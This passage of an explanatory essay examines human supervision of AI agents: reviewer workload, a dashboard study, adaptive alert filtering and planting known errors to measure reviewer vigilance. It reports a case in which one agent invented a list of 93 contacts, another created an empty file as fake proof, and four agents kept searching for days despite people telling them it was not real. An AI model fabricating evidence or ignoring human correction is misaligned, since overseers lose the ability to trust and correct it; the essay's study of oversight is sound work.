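Adding agents can quickly fill a supervisor's time. Suppose each agent makes a request every four minutes, and the supervisor should be busy at most 80 per cent of the time. People needed 33 seconds per decision with Hossain and colleagues' organised display, so one person could supervise five agents. They needed only 16 seconds with the short description, so one person could supervise 11 agents, but would approve more than half of the unsafe requests. A company that counts only completed work might well prefer the short description.

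Long and colleagues built a dashboard for working with several agents at once. It shows which tasks depend on each other, summarises what each agent is doing and highlights any agent waiting for an answer. Sixteen developers each worked on one project with it and one without. With the dashboard, they completed 63 per cent more tasks per minute and, at their busiest, ran about one more agent at once.

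However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at correcting the agents. They did not have to review the code, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have caught more mistakes. They also used some of the saved effort to run another agent.

Agents that work together can also spread one another's errors. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a public experiment in which several agents organised an event. One of them invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it was not real.

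A supervisor who saw four agents refer to the same contact list might reasonably have believed in it, just as an operator might trust several alarms without knowing that they share a sensor. The agents came from more than one company, but using different models does not guarantee independent errors. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong.

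Reid and colleagues also point out that when several agents share a task, each agent's log can be clear while the reason for their joint decision is spread across all the logs. They recommend software that searches and groups these logs, but it would have to connect related events to solve the problem MISO's operators had with their list of circuit breakers in 2003.

### Proposed remedies

Most remedies proposed in 2026 are meant to protect the reviewer's attention. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum number of reviews per person. When requests exceed that limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Supervisors of agents have an advantage here, because plant operators cannot usually pause a spreading fault. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent and undo its work.

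Reid et al. and Mitchell et al. would both leave routine actions to automated rules and important ones to people. This has the same weakness as fixed alarm priorities. Sending a file to an approved auditor would probably count as low risk, but in the invoice example it was the action that mattered. The rules would have to take the file's history into account.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting agents finish a unit of work so that people can review related actions together, which should give them some of the context they lack. This works for changes that are easy to undo, but not for a payment or a deleted database. To counter the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, they propose regular breaks, rotation between jobs and practice at doing the work without AI.

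Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the flow of alerts to the situation. On their submarine, software would estimate how busy the crew was from data such as depth and the number of nearby vessels. It would hold back minor alerts during an emergency, but show more of them when outside connections made an intrusion more likely. It would keep the hidden alerts for later inspection and still send people a sample, to stop them relying completely on the software. The central idea is that such data can predict how well people review, which Conklin and colleagues describe as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

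The most useful proposal may be to plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewer catches, because the number of approvals doesn't measure their quality. Anthropic's experiment did this once per tester. An organisation could do it continually, and give reviewers a break or a lighter load when their detection rate fell. Planted errors might also keep people alert by making bad requests more common, unless reviewers learned to recognise them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to judge staff, and reviewers who feared that might start refusing harmless requests to look careful.
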